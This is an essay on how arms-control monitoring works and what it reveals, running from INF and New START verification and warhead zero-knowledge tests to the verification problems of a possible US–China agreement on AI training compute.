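The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Reagan administration had at first demanded the right to inspect any site at short notice. When Moscow seemed willing to agree, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors could see at American weapons plants and intelligence sites, and the administration dropped the demand.

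The United States kept a narrower demand, for permanent inspectors at Votkinsk, a missile plant near the Urals. Even for this, Moscow wanted access to an American plant. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* reported during the negotiations that Soviet inspectors might end up at a Colorado factory that made parts for the MX, a missile the treaty didn't cover. The two governments settled on a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, which the treaty banned.

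Votkinsk mattered because it had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the missiles' first stages looked alike, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The United States feared that an SS-20 might leave in an SS-25 canister. The missiles differed inside the canister, where the second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on an SS-25.

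From July 1988, American inspectors watched the gates around the clock and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. As many as 30 could live there at a time, but none could enter the plant. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured passing vehicles, while the Soviet inspectors in Utah had only four cameras and a striped measuring pole.

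Railcars shorter than 14 metres could leave without further inspection. If a longer railcar was supposedly carrying something other than a missile, the inspectors could look inside. If the railcar was carrying an SS-25, they measured the missile's canister, and eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened.

Opening eight canisters a year was a useful deterrent, but the sample was small. If 80 missiles left the plant in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, opening eight canisters at random would find it only one time in ten. If eight were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 59 percent. The Americans wanted to X-ray every missile.

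### What the X-ray machine could see

An X-ray of a whole missile would have revealed a great deal about a modern weapon that the treaty didn't limit. In December 1989, the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* that restricted CargoScan, the X-ray machine, to the necessary measurements.

CargoScan was allowed to image only the missile's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that section, the image could show only the areas near the missile's top and bottom edges, leaving out a band 139 centimetres wide along the middle. These edges were enough to show where the straight casing began to curve at each end, and so how long it was. Each pixel represented about 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles covered about 28 pixels.

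Soviet officials could enforce these limits themselves. They marked the outside of the railcar to show where the beam should start and stop, and they could shield the rest of the missile. They also attached radiation detectors inside and outside the permitted area, which both sides read after each scan. If the image extended beyond that area, the American inspectors had to erase it while Soviet officials watched, then scan again. If the machine broke down and the inspectors couldn't repair it within four hours, the railcar could usually leave without a scan.

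The memorandum took a similar approach to the neutron detectors that American inspectors used at missile bases. The United States had to bring three, and the Soviet Union could choose one, buy it and study it for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the others. This made it risky to hide an extra function in the detectors, because the Americans couldn't know which one the Soviets would choose.

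The inspectors first used the detectors to measure two missiles of each type, and kept the SS-25 readings for comparison. If every later reading from a canister was within 50 percent of them, the inspectors accepted the missile inside as an SS-25. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at each site regardless of the readings.

### The confrontation of March 1990

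The two sides still quarreled over whether CargoScan complied with the rules. American experts declared the machine ready after installing and testing its X-ray source in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to its safety, the joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they wanted to be sure the machine would not photograph more of the missile than necessary. The objection to the tape was reasonable on those grounds, since a tape might preserve an image that the inspectors had agreed to erase.

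On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused an American request to scan it. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building at the gate, under American observation, while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March the plant's managers removed it without a scan, though they first let the inspectors open the canister. Two more railcars soon left unscanned after inspectors examined them by hand.

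Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days working through the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections and still let the machine do what the memorandum allowed. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

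The confrontation was easier to resolve because both sides agreed on what the scan should show. They disagreed about whether one machine met a written description, which engineers could test. The inspectors could also use their older methods when a scan was missing. Improving relations between Moscow and Washington must have helped too.

Monitoring one gate had limits. In the same month, American officials learned that East Germany had been secretly holding 24 SS-23s, a banned missile type once assembled at Votkinsk. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. If so, they had left Soviet control before the inspectors could have known about them, and an X-ray machine at Votkinsk would not have detected them.

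### Managed access

Gate monitoring works when both sides know which building matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also had to address suspicions about undeclared sites. It lets a member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but the host can use "managed access" to protect unrelated secrets. The host may put papers and equipment out of sight, limit chemical analysis to checking for substances relevant to the treaty, and let inspectors pick some of the rooms at random instead of showing them all.

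If the host withholds something, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item does not violate the convention. For example, it might refuse to show a production line but let inspectors test the waste from it. A cover looks the same whether it hides a trade secret or a weapon, and inspectors can reduce but not remove this doubt by choosing which rooms to see. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so experience of managed access in these inspections comes from practice exercises.

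### Why both sides must trust the same device

A warhead is harder to inspect than a missile because the measurements that would prove it is genuine would also reveal its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that design secrets could help another country or a terrorist group build a better bomb, and could let a rival model the weapons more precisely. Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START limited deployed strategic warheads but did not count stored or shorter-range ones. A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to check that each object brought in for dismantling was a real warhead.

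One option is an information barrier, equipment that takes the secret measurement but reports only an agreed result. A radiation detector inside a sealed box might record the full spectrum from a warhead, compare it with a stored spectrum from a reference warhead, and light a green or red lamp to show whether the two match. Inspectors might choose the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles to be confident that it is genuine.

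An information barrier keeps the warhead's radiation spectrum inside the measuring device, so both sides have to trust that device. The host fears that the inspector may have altered it to store or transmit the spectrum, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a passing result for a fake warhead. The inspector can't check the result with a private instrument because the host won't allow an unknown device near a warhead.

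Opening the box may not help, since modern chips contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose simpler chips are easier to examine.

Kowitt and colleagues removed digital electronics from the measurement. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector.

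The circuit relies on faster neutrons arriving sooner. Different kinds of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies, so a shortage of arrivals at a particular moment shows which kind is present. The circuit blocks everything outside two short periods agreed in advance, counts the neutrons that arrive during them and displays the total on a row of lights. Those counts might still reveal something, so the host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspector sees the combined effect of the foil and the object, which is enough to compare two objects but not to work out what either contains.

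### The zero-knowledge method

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For warheads, the statement is that an inspected object is the same as the reference warhead. Researchers have since considered related methods for AI.

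Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a simple version. Their detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so there are no electronics to hack. The inspection would work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles each detector should contain at the end. This is the number it would show if nothing stood in the neutron beam.
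2. In private, the host works out how many bubbles a genuine warhead would produce in each detector. It preloads the detectors with the missing number.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the objects and the energy of the beam. The host presents a set of preloaded detectors for each object, including the reference warhead.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
5. Neutrons pass through each object into its detectors, while both sides measure the strength of the beam.
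6. Both sides count the bubbles. If every detector shows the agreed number, allowing for random variation, the objects match.

The table gives a simplified example with an agreed total of 1,200. It uses two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium, as in the experiment, and the neutron-blocking rates that Philippe and colleagues report for those metals.

| In front of the detector | Preloaded bubbles | Total with the genuine object | Total if the steel and aluminium are swapped |
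|---|---|---|---|
| Steel cube | 820 | 1,200 | 1,460 |
| Aluminium cube | 560 | 1,200 | 940 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

With the genuine object, the inspector sees 1,200 everywhere, a result they could have predicted. Real counts would vary by about 35 either way. The inspector learns nothing from that variation either, because in the ideal case it depends only on the total and not on how much of it the host preloaded. With the swapped cubes, two of the counts differ from 1,200 by much more than chance would explain.

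A dishonest host could try to preload the detectors to match a fake. The random choice in step 4 is meant to stop this. Suppose there are ten objects, one of them the reference, and the host replaces the other nine with fakes. It prepares nine false preloads and one honest one. The trick works perfectly only if the inspector happens to give the honest set to the reference warhead, which has a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise at least one object gets the wrong set. If the test misses such a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping is

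1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 19 percent

Repeating the inspection with new preloads lowers the chance further. After three independent rounds it would be less than 1 percent.

Protecting secrets depends on the host's honesty and care. When a preload doesn't match, the pattern of bubbles reveals something about the object. This gives the host a reason not to cheat, but an honest host could also expose part of its design by preparing the detectors incorrectly.

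### What the experiments have shown

Philippe and colleagues tested one matching object and four altered ones, using seven detectors. They report that the method could detect significant changes and confirmed the matching object without revealing its shape or composition. But the objects contained only steel and aluminium, and the team tested them at one angle and one beam energy. Two of the four researchers, Glaser and Goldston, had proposed the method, so the experiment was not an independent check.

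The 2026 circuit was tested on materials closer to those in real weapons. At an American national laboratory, Kowitt and colleagues used plates of highly enriched uranium as the genuine object and plates of depleted uranium as the fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched uranium agreed with one another and differed from those of the depleted uranium. The researchers used digital equipment to calibrate the circuit and validate the results, but disconnected that equipment for the measurements behind their conclusions.

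The experiments show that the physics works on simple objects in cooperative laboratories, but not that two rival governments would accept the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component during manufacture or shipping. They leave open how the parties would certify the circuit, and they do not address how to authenticate the detector, power supply, cables or neutron source. They also cite a study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the same line of work, so interest extends beyond the United States.

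Even a perfect comparison would show only that an object matches the reference, so its value would depend on the evidence that the reference is a real warhead. It also couldn't find a warhead that the host has hidden elsewhere. Inspectors would still need seals, records and some way to follow each warhead from the missile to the workshop.

### Where the limits stop working

CargoScan and the warhead tests can hide so much because inspectors use them to settle a narrow question, such as whether a missile stage is 2.87 or 3.07 metres long. Inspectors searching for something undeclared can't narrow the question this way. UNSCOM couldn't have specified in advance which Iraqi radio conversations would reveal a hidden weapon, so it recorded all the traffic it could.

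The inspected object also has to stay the same. The INF memorandum gave the dimensions of the SS-25's second stage to the centimetre, so a new missile would have required new limits on the X-ray. Every type of warhead would need its own reference. If repairs or ageing changed a genuine warhead enough to fail the test, the host would be falsely accused and would also lose some of its secrets. The parties would have to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure, and a generous tolerance would make it easier to build a fake that passes.

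Both sides must be able to examine the monitoring equipment, which becomes harder as the equipment becomes more advanced. A Soviet engineer in 1990 could buy a neutron detector and take it apart, but nobody can inspect every transistor in a modern processor. Using older or simpler parts restores some confidence but limits what the equipment can measure, and it offers little help when inspectors need to monitor modern computers.

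Disputes are easier to settle when the parties have agreed on a procedure and an alternative to the disputed equipment. At Votkinsk, the parties could send experts and open a canister. Open Skies also had a commission, which approved Russia's digital cameras, but this could not satisfy American officials who objected to Russia having the pictures at all.

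## What monitoring has prevented and what its loss costs

The restrictions on CargoScan and the warhead tests are worthwhile only if the information that remains is useful. Some of the best evidence that such information is useful comes from before any missile treaty existed, when American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than American officials feared.

### The missile gap

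After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many American officials expected the Soviets to build intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States could. Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting about Soviet missile production. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country by May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down and the flights stopped.

That August, a Corona satellite returned the first useful film from orbit. It covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. But analysts needed many more pictures, because finding no missiles meant little until they had searched most of the places where missiles could be. In June 1961 the American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. The Air Force thought there were more, while the Army and Navy thought there were only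 a few. In September, after further Corona flights, the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably between four and six.

The correction came partly from the photographs and partly from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, who also reported that the force was small. It removed one argument for building even more American missiles, though the build-up still went on to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 President Johnson told an audience in Nashville that satellite photographs had shown earlier guesses to be badly wrong, and that the United States had been building things it didn't need.

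The new estimate calmed fears of Soviet superiority, but by revealing Soviet weakness it also made an attack look easier. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces, which was conceivable because there were so few targets. Kennedy never ordered the attack.

### What satellites made possible in 1972

The freeze proposed in 1964 failed over inspections. American officials concluded that they couldn't judge Soviet compliance without inspections, but they worried that inspectors checking a ban on new re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn about American warheads and the devices that help them get past missile defences. Satellites later helped make SALT I acceptable.

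Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with resolving this dilemma. Corona had been returning film since 1960, before the freeze talks, though they write as though the United States first put spy satellites into orbit after those talks. By 1972, satellites photographed launch sites more often and in more detail, and American officials had come to trust the results. The Soviet Union had also caught up in the number of launchers. SALT I held the United States to 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to about 1,600. Satellites were probably necessary for the agreement but not sufficient.

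Political leaders also had to want a limit. In *No Losers*, Perkovich traces the talks to a secret letter that Johnson sent the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in January 1967. Johnson warned that if each side built missile defences and more weapons to defeat them, both would pay "colossal costs" without becoming much safer.

SALT I relied on satellites, which could show how many silos each country had but not how many warheads were inside a missile, so the agreement did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on individual missiles, expanding their arsenals without violating the agreement.

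### The sensors in Sinai

Egypt and Israel needed warning of an attack rather than a count of weapons. In September 1975, two years after their last war, they agreed that Israeli forces would withdraw from the Giddi and Mitla passes, which an army crossing the western Sinai would probably have to use. Each feared the other might seize the passes by surprise.

The United States agreed to watch the passes with no more than 200 civilians. They ran three watch stations and placed unattended sensors at both ends of each pass. The sensors detected ground vibrations, sounds and infrared radiation from people and vehicles. When a sensor went off, the Americans tried to identify the cause from a watch station. They had to immediately notify Egypt, Israel and the UN peacekeepers of any movement of armed forces into the passes or visible preparations for it.

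Egypt and Israel received the same reports, so neither depended on the other's version of events. The peacekeepers controlled the zone between the armies and could investigate intrusions on the spot. The two countries could take unresolved disputes to a joint commission that met under the UN's chief coordinator for peacekeeping in the region. The Americans reported some unauthorised movements, but none led to fighting.

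The sensors revealed little of military value because they watched a strip of desert from which both armies had withdrawn. An Egyptian commander learned nothing from them about Israeli bases. Egypt and Israel did the more sensitive surveillance themselves. Each kept one station, with up to 250 people, for watching the other, and the Americans checked who and what entered and left each station.

The system ran from February 1976 until early 1980, by which time Egypt and Israel had signed a peace treaty. It doesn't deserve much credit for the treaty, since both governments had strong reasons to make peace. The design also relied on unusual geography, with two narrow passes to watch, and didn't require looking inside either side's bases. But the system let two recent enemies withdraw their forces without trusting each other to stay out.

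### What New START let each side see

New START limited the warheads on deployed missiles and let inspectors check them, which SALT I could not do. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at missile, submarine and bomber bases. At a missile or submarine base, the host first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the host opened it so they could count its warheads. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

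Inspecting ten missiles a year was enough to discourage large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 50 of them. Ten random checks would have about a 74 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the country cheated on only five missiles, the chance would be about 12 percent.

Both countries used their inspection rights almost in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections between February 2011 and the start of the pandemic in 2020. Each country was allowed 18 a year, or 324 for both over nine years. They had also exchanged 21,727 notifications by early 2021, and The Public's Radio's *For the first time in decades* reports more than 25,000 over the treaty's life. One rule required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk,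 so that American satellites could look for it.

### How the monitoring ended

The two countries stopped inspections in the spring of 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In a February 2023 speech, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and asked why Russia should let Americans inspect such places. He was invoking the fear that inspectors will help an attacker, although no American had inspected a Russian base under the treaty for almost three years. The Federation of American Scientists notes that he also made resuming the treaty conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine.

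Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States withheld its own data in March and its notifications from June. It also stopped sharing telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, and suspended Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites. Most of the treaty's verification had already stopped three years earlier. The table compares what each side could learn when the treaty was working with what it can learn now.

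| Question | With New START working | Now |
|---|---|---|
| How many launchers does the other side have? | Declarations, satellites and inspections | Satellites, with more doubt about mobile launchers |
| How many warheads are on its missiles? | A declaration twice a year, with totals for each base | Intelligence estimates |
| How many are on a particular missile? | A declaration, and a count of one missile per visit | No direct check |
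| Has a missile gone into storage? | A notification | Satellites, if they catch the move |
| How did a missile perform in a test? | Shared data on up to five launches a year | Each side's own sensors |

### What the loss has cost so far

The best evidence of the effect of losing monitoring is the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number. Without declarations or inspections, the department could not certify that Russia had complied.

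This loss of knowledge is modest. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the United States reached this assessment through national technical means. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty, and it found that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. An analyst told The Washington Times (2026) that "we just basically get nothing now", which is true of information supplied under the treaty but not of American intelligence as a whole.

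The uncertainty will grow if either side adds warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put about 400 more on its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. Together these equal about two-fifths of the old limit, and Russia could add them without building new launchers that satellites could count. The United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines, which is below the theoretical maximum. Each addition would take time and leave some signs, such as submarines returning to port for loading, but satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

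Planners who can't measure the other side's force tend to prepare for the worst plausible version of it. The missile gap is the obvious precedent, although American intelligence about Russia is now far better than it was in 1960. No good public evidence yet shows that the loss of New START's data has itself caused either country to deploy more warheads. American officials who favour a larger force also cite China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, neither of which the treaty limited.

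### No replacement by December 2026

Liang reported that six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither side can now use the treaty's methods to check such a promise. The Kremlin said both governments saw a need to start new talks as soon as possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a treaty with more members. But by October there was no bilateral dialogue, according to Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov (Vedomosti, 2026).

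On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that their declaration set no date for the dialogue and did not mention talks on reducing arsenals. China has consistently refused three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirmed that no bilateral or multilateral negotiations were under way.

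### Why successes are hard to count

The harm monitoring causes is easier to see than the crises it prevents. Newspapers report it when inspectors turn out to have carried listening devices, but they have nothing to report when a notification explains why a missile has left its base and an analyst files it. If monitoring had prevented ten crises and caused two, the public record would show the two and perhaps none of the ten, so judging monitoring by its known incidents would make it look purely harmful.

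Some harms of monitoring are just as hard to see. Successful spies keep their spying secret, and the alleged antennas in Iraq became public only because people talked to a reporter. When fear of inspection keeps governments from signing an agreement, there is also little evidence of this outside their archives.

Comparing monitored rivals with unmonitored ones wouldn't solve the problem, because governments are more likely to accept monitoring when they already get on. Perkovich recalls a Cold War joke that arms control is possible only when relations are good enough not to need it, but he replies that restraint can also improve relations. Both could be true of New START, whose monitoring worked while relations were tolerable and collapsed during the war in Ukraine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits treaties with helping to reduce the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the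 mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but the end of the Cold War would have led to some of those cuts even without inspectors.

Years without a crisis are also weak evidence that monitoring works. Suppose the chance of a serious nuclear crisis is 5 percent a year without monitoring and 2.5 percent with it. The chance of nine years without a crisis, about as long as New START's inspections lasted, would then be 63 percent without monitoring and 80 percent with it. Even though monitoring halved the annual risk, nine crisis-free years would be only about 1.3 times as likely with it as without. It would take about 115 crisis-free years for that ratio to reach 20. For the same reason, nine years without a known inspection scandal do not prove that inspections are safe.

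Corona shows that monitoring can correct a dangerous overestimate, and Iraq shows that a government can exploit inspections for espionage. These cases also show how each outcome happened, but there are too few to estimate how often either will happen under other agreements. Counting one against the other would be meaningless because the stakes differ so much. The uncertainty over Iran's uranium shows what information inspectors could have given other governments, but not whether that information would have prevented further strikes.

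Records of what officials believed before and after seeing the evidence are more informative than a count of crises. Such records exist for the missile estimates of June and September 1961. For New START, much of the equivalent material is still classified, including an annex to the State Department's report covering 2024.

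## What monitoring an AI agreement would expose

An inspector who checks one activity at a data centre may learn about others. A data centre that trains AI models may also process payments, answer chatbot users and analyse intelligence, sometimes on the same chips. By contrast, the missile launchers that the Corona satellites were used to look for have little use except in war.

No international agreement limits or monitors AI training, so nobody has seen one cause harm. Even without an agreement, Iran has struck data centres in a war, and China has accused an American chip maker of leaving its products open to intruders. How an agreement would change these risks is conjecture.

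### The reference case

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China about training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Each country would have to declare in advance any run that needed more than a set amount of computation, and could then carry it out under monitoring. Failing to declare such a run would violate the agreement. A joint secretariat would compare records from laboratories and cloud companies with inventories of chips, and could ask for access if something looked wrong.

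Such an agreement would give warning without limiting anyone's progress. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that believed it was about to gain a lasting advantage would have no reason to tell its rival. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

Daley doesn't set a threshold. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, about five times what he estimated GPT-4 had needed. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days.

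### What a monitor would have to see

Checking the declarations would require several kinds of information, and each would reveal more than whether a country was complying.

| What the monitor sees | What it helps to check | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Whether a country could carry out a large run | How much computing power it could mobilise, and where it is short |
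| Location of data centres | Whether it has declared all its large sites | Where to aim an attack |
| Power use | Whether the chips are busy | Work schedules, breakdowns and spare capacity |
| Traffic between chips | Whether they are working on one large run | How the laboratory organises training, and possibly parts of the model |
| Code, data and models | Whether the work matches the declaration | Training methods, the model itself and any military use |

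The less intrusive measures are also less conclusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure none left the building. This would show whether a country had the means for a large run, but not whether it was carrying one out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe ways to learn more in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: logs kept by the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They caution that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these tools.

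Even totals alone can reveal how a company uses its chips. Suppose a company declares a run of 3 × 10^26 operations that lasted 90 days. Assuming the same speed per chip as before, a monitor can calculate that the run used about 96,000 chips. If the inventory shows that the company has 120,000, the run occupied four-fifths of them and left few for anything else. A monitor who already knew how many chips the run used could use the same calculation to find how efficiently the company uses them, which its competitors would like to know.

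A series of such reports would reveal more than any single one. Daley points out that a series could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that a rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The rival could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so a laboratory deciding what to disclose would have to guess what a rival could learn from it with future software.

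### Secrets on shared computers

For many AI companies, the most valuable secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A copy of the weights is therefore much more useful to someone who wants the model than a photograph of a missile is to a country that wants the missile.

Counting chips or measuring electricity would not expose a model's weights, but checking what the chips computed might. Scher and Thiergart describe one method in which a verifier repeats part of a declared run and compares the results. Doing this safely would require a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code, data or model, which they call "a tall order". A spy who got into that centre might find material from several companies.

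The added risk from monitoring depends on how well the companies already protect themselves. Belfield, citing a five-level scale from RAND, wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A foreign intelligence service could presumably have broken into such a company without a treaty. But as companies improve their security, a monitoring channel could become the easiest way in.

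Military work creates a different problem because AI's military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often work in the same way. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Arms control has the worst prospects when both conditions hold, as they do for fermenters.

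Exempting classified work from monitoring would reduce this exposure, but a large exemption could defeat the agreement. If a quarter of the 120,000 chips in the example were exempt, those 30,000 chips could complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in about three months. The exemption would have to be much smaller, or monitors would need another way to confirm that the exempt chips were not training a large model.

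Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring separate hardware or agreed markings. Monitors would then have less reason to look inside civilian systems, but clearer markings would also help an attacker identify military systems.

### Chips as a way in

A chip that reports on its own use might also report other information. China raised a similar concern in 2025 about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden features that let an outsider gain access or control. The regulator offered no technical proof with its summons, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoors. China already distrusted the chips, even though no one had yet asked it to accept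 chips as treaty monitors.

American plans to track chips gave the regulator a reason to ask what the chips were sending and to whom. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring a way to check the location of advanced chips after export, mainly to catch smuggling. Nvidia later announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their chips, including where they were. Treaty monitoring has a different purpose from smuggling controls, but it would raise the same question for a chip's owner.

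Checking a chip's location need not reveal what the chip is doing. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret digital key to prove its identity. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed report by a chip or computer about what it is or what it has run. If a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The result can be imprecise enough to show which country a chip is in but not which building.

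The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. The owner also worries that the chip does more than sign replies. As with the warhead detectors, both sides would have to trust the device, but neither could fully check a modern processor. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of monitoring through chips. The United States would have this problem with reports from processors made in China.

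Monitoring under an AI agreement could be used for spying, as UNSCOM's camera relays allegedly were, but it would involve millions of chips that their owners had bought for ordinary work. Adding a monitoring function to those chips later would give a supplier's government access to far more places than a team of inspectors could visit.

### Permitted work that looks forbidden

A data centre full of busy chips may be training one very large model, training many small ones or answering users' questions. Only the first would need a declaration in the reference case. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to use power consumption and similar measurements to tell these activities apart if a government is trying to disguise them. An honest company might also produce an unfamiliar pattern by changing its software or cooling system.

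Because permitted work would vastly outnumber violations, most suspicious patterns could be innocent, just as most seismic alarms were. Analysts could ask for more intrusive evidence, but a compliant country might refuse because it had lawful secrets to protect, and its refusal would look the same as a cheating country's.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes a hypothetical misunderstanding in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. A declaration under an agreement might prevent this particular mistake by explaining what the chips were for, if Washington believed it.

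A country could also hide a forbidden training run by dividing it among several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could together train one model to a threshold of 10^26 operations in 96 days, although each site would perform only about 1.7 × 10^25. The sites would have to exchange data during training, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training are making this easier. They conclude that monitors may need to watch even fairly small data centres, which would expose many more businesses that had nothing to do with the largest models.

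Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Daley notes that better algorithms could let a training run below the threshold produce a model the agreement was meant to give warning of, and that some models gain abilities when they use more computing time on each answer, without further training. Arnold points to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 surprised American officials because it had cost much less to develop than leading American models. None of these developments would necessarily involve cheating, but a government surprised by a rival's new model might suspect it.

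Monitors would have less time to resolve such doubts than seismologists had after the tremor near Novaya Zemlya, because anyone who has a completed model can copy it quickly. Daley writes that if an agreement detects a training run only after the model is complete, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

### Data centres as military targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone that came down nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported structural damage, power cuts and further damage from the water used to fight fires. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data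 centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, an industry body, considered the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that if one zone fails, the others can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in its Emirati region, and several large banks reported disruption. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran claimed in July to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline.

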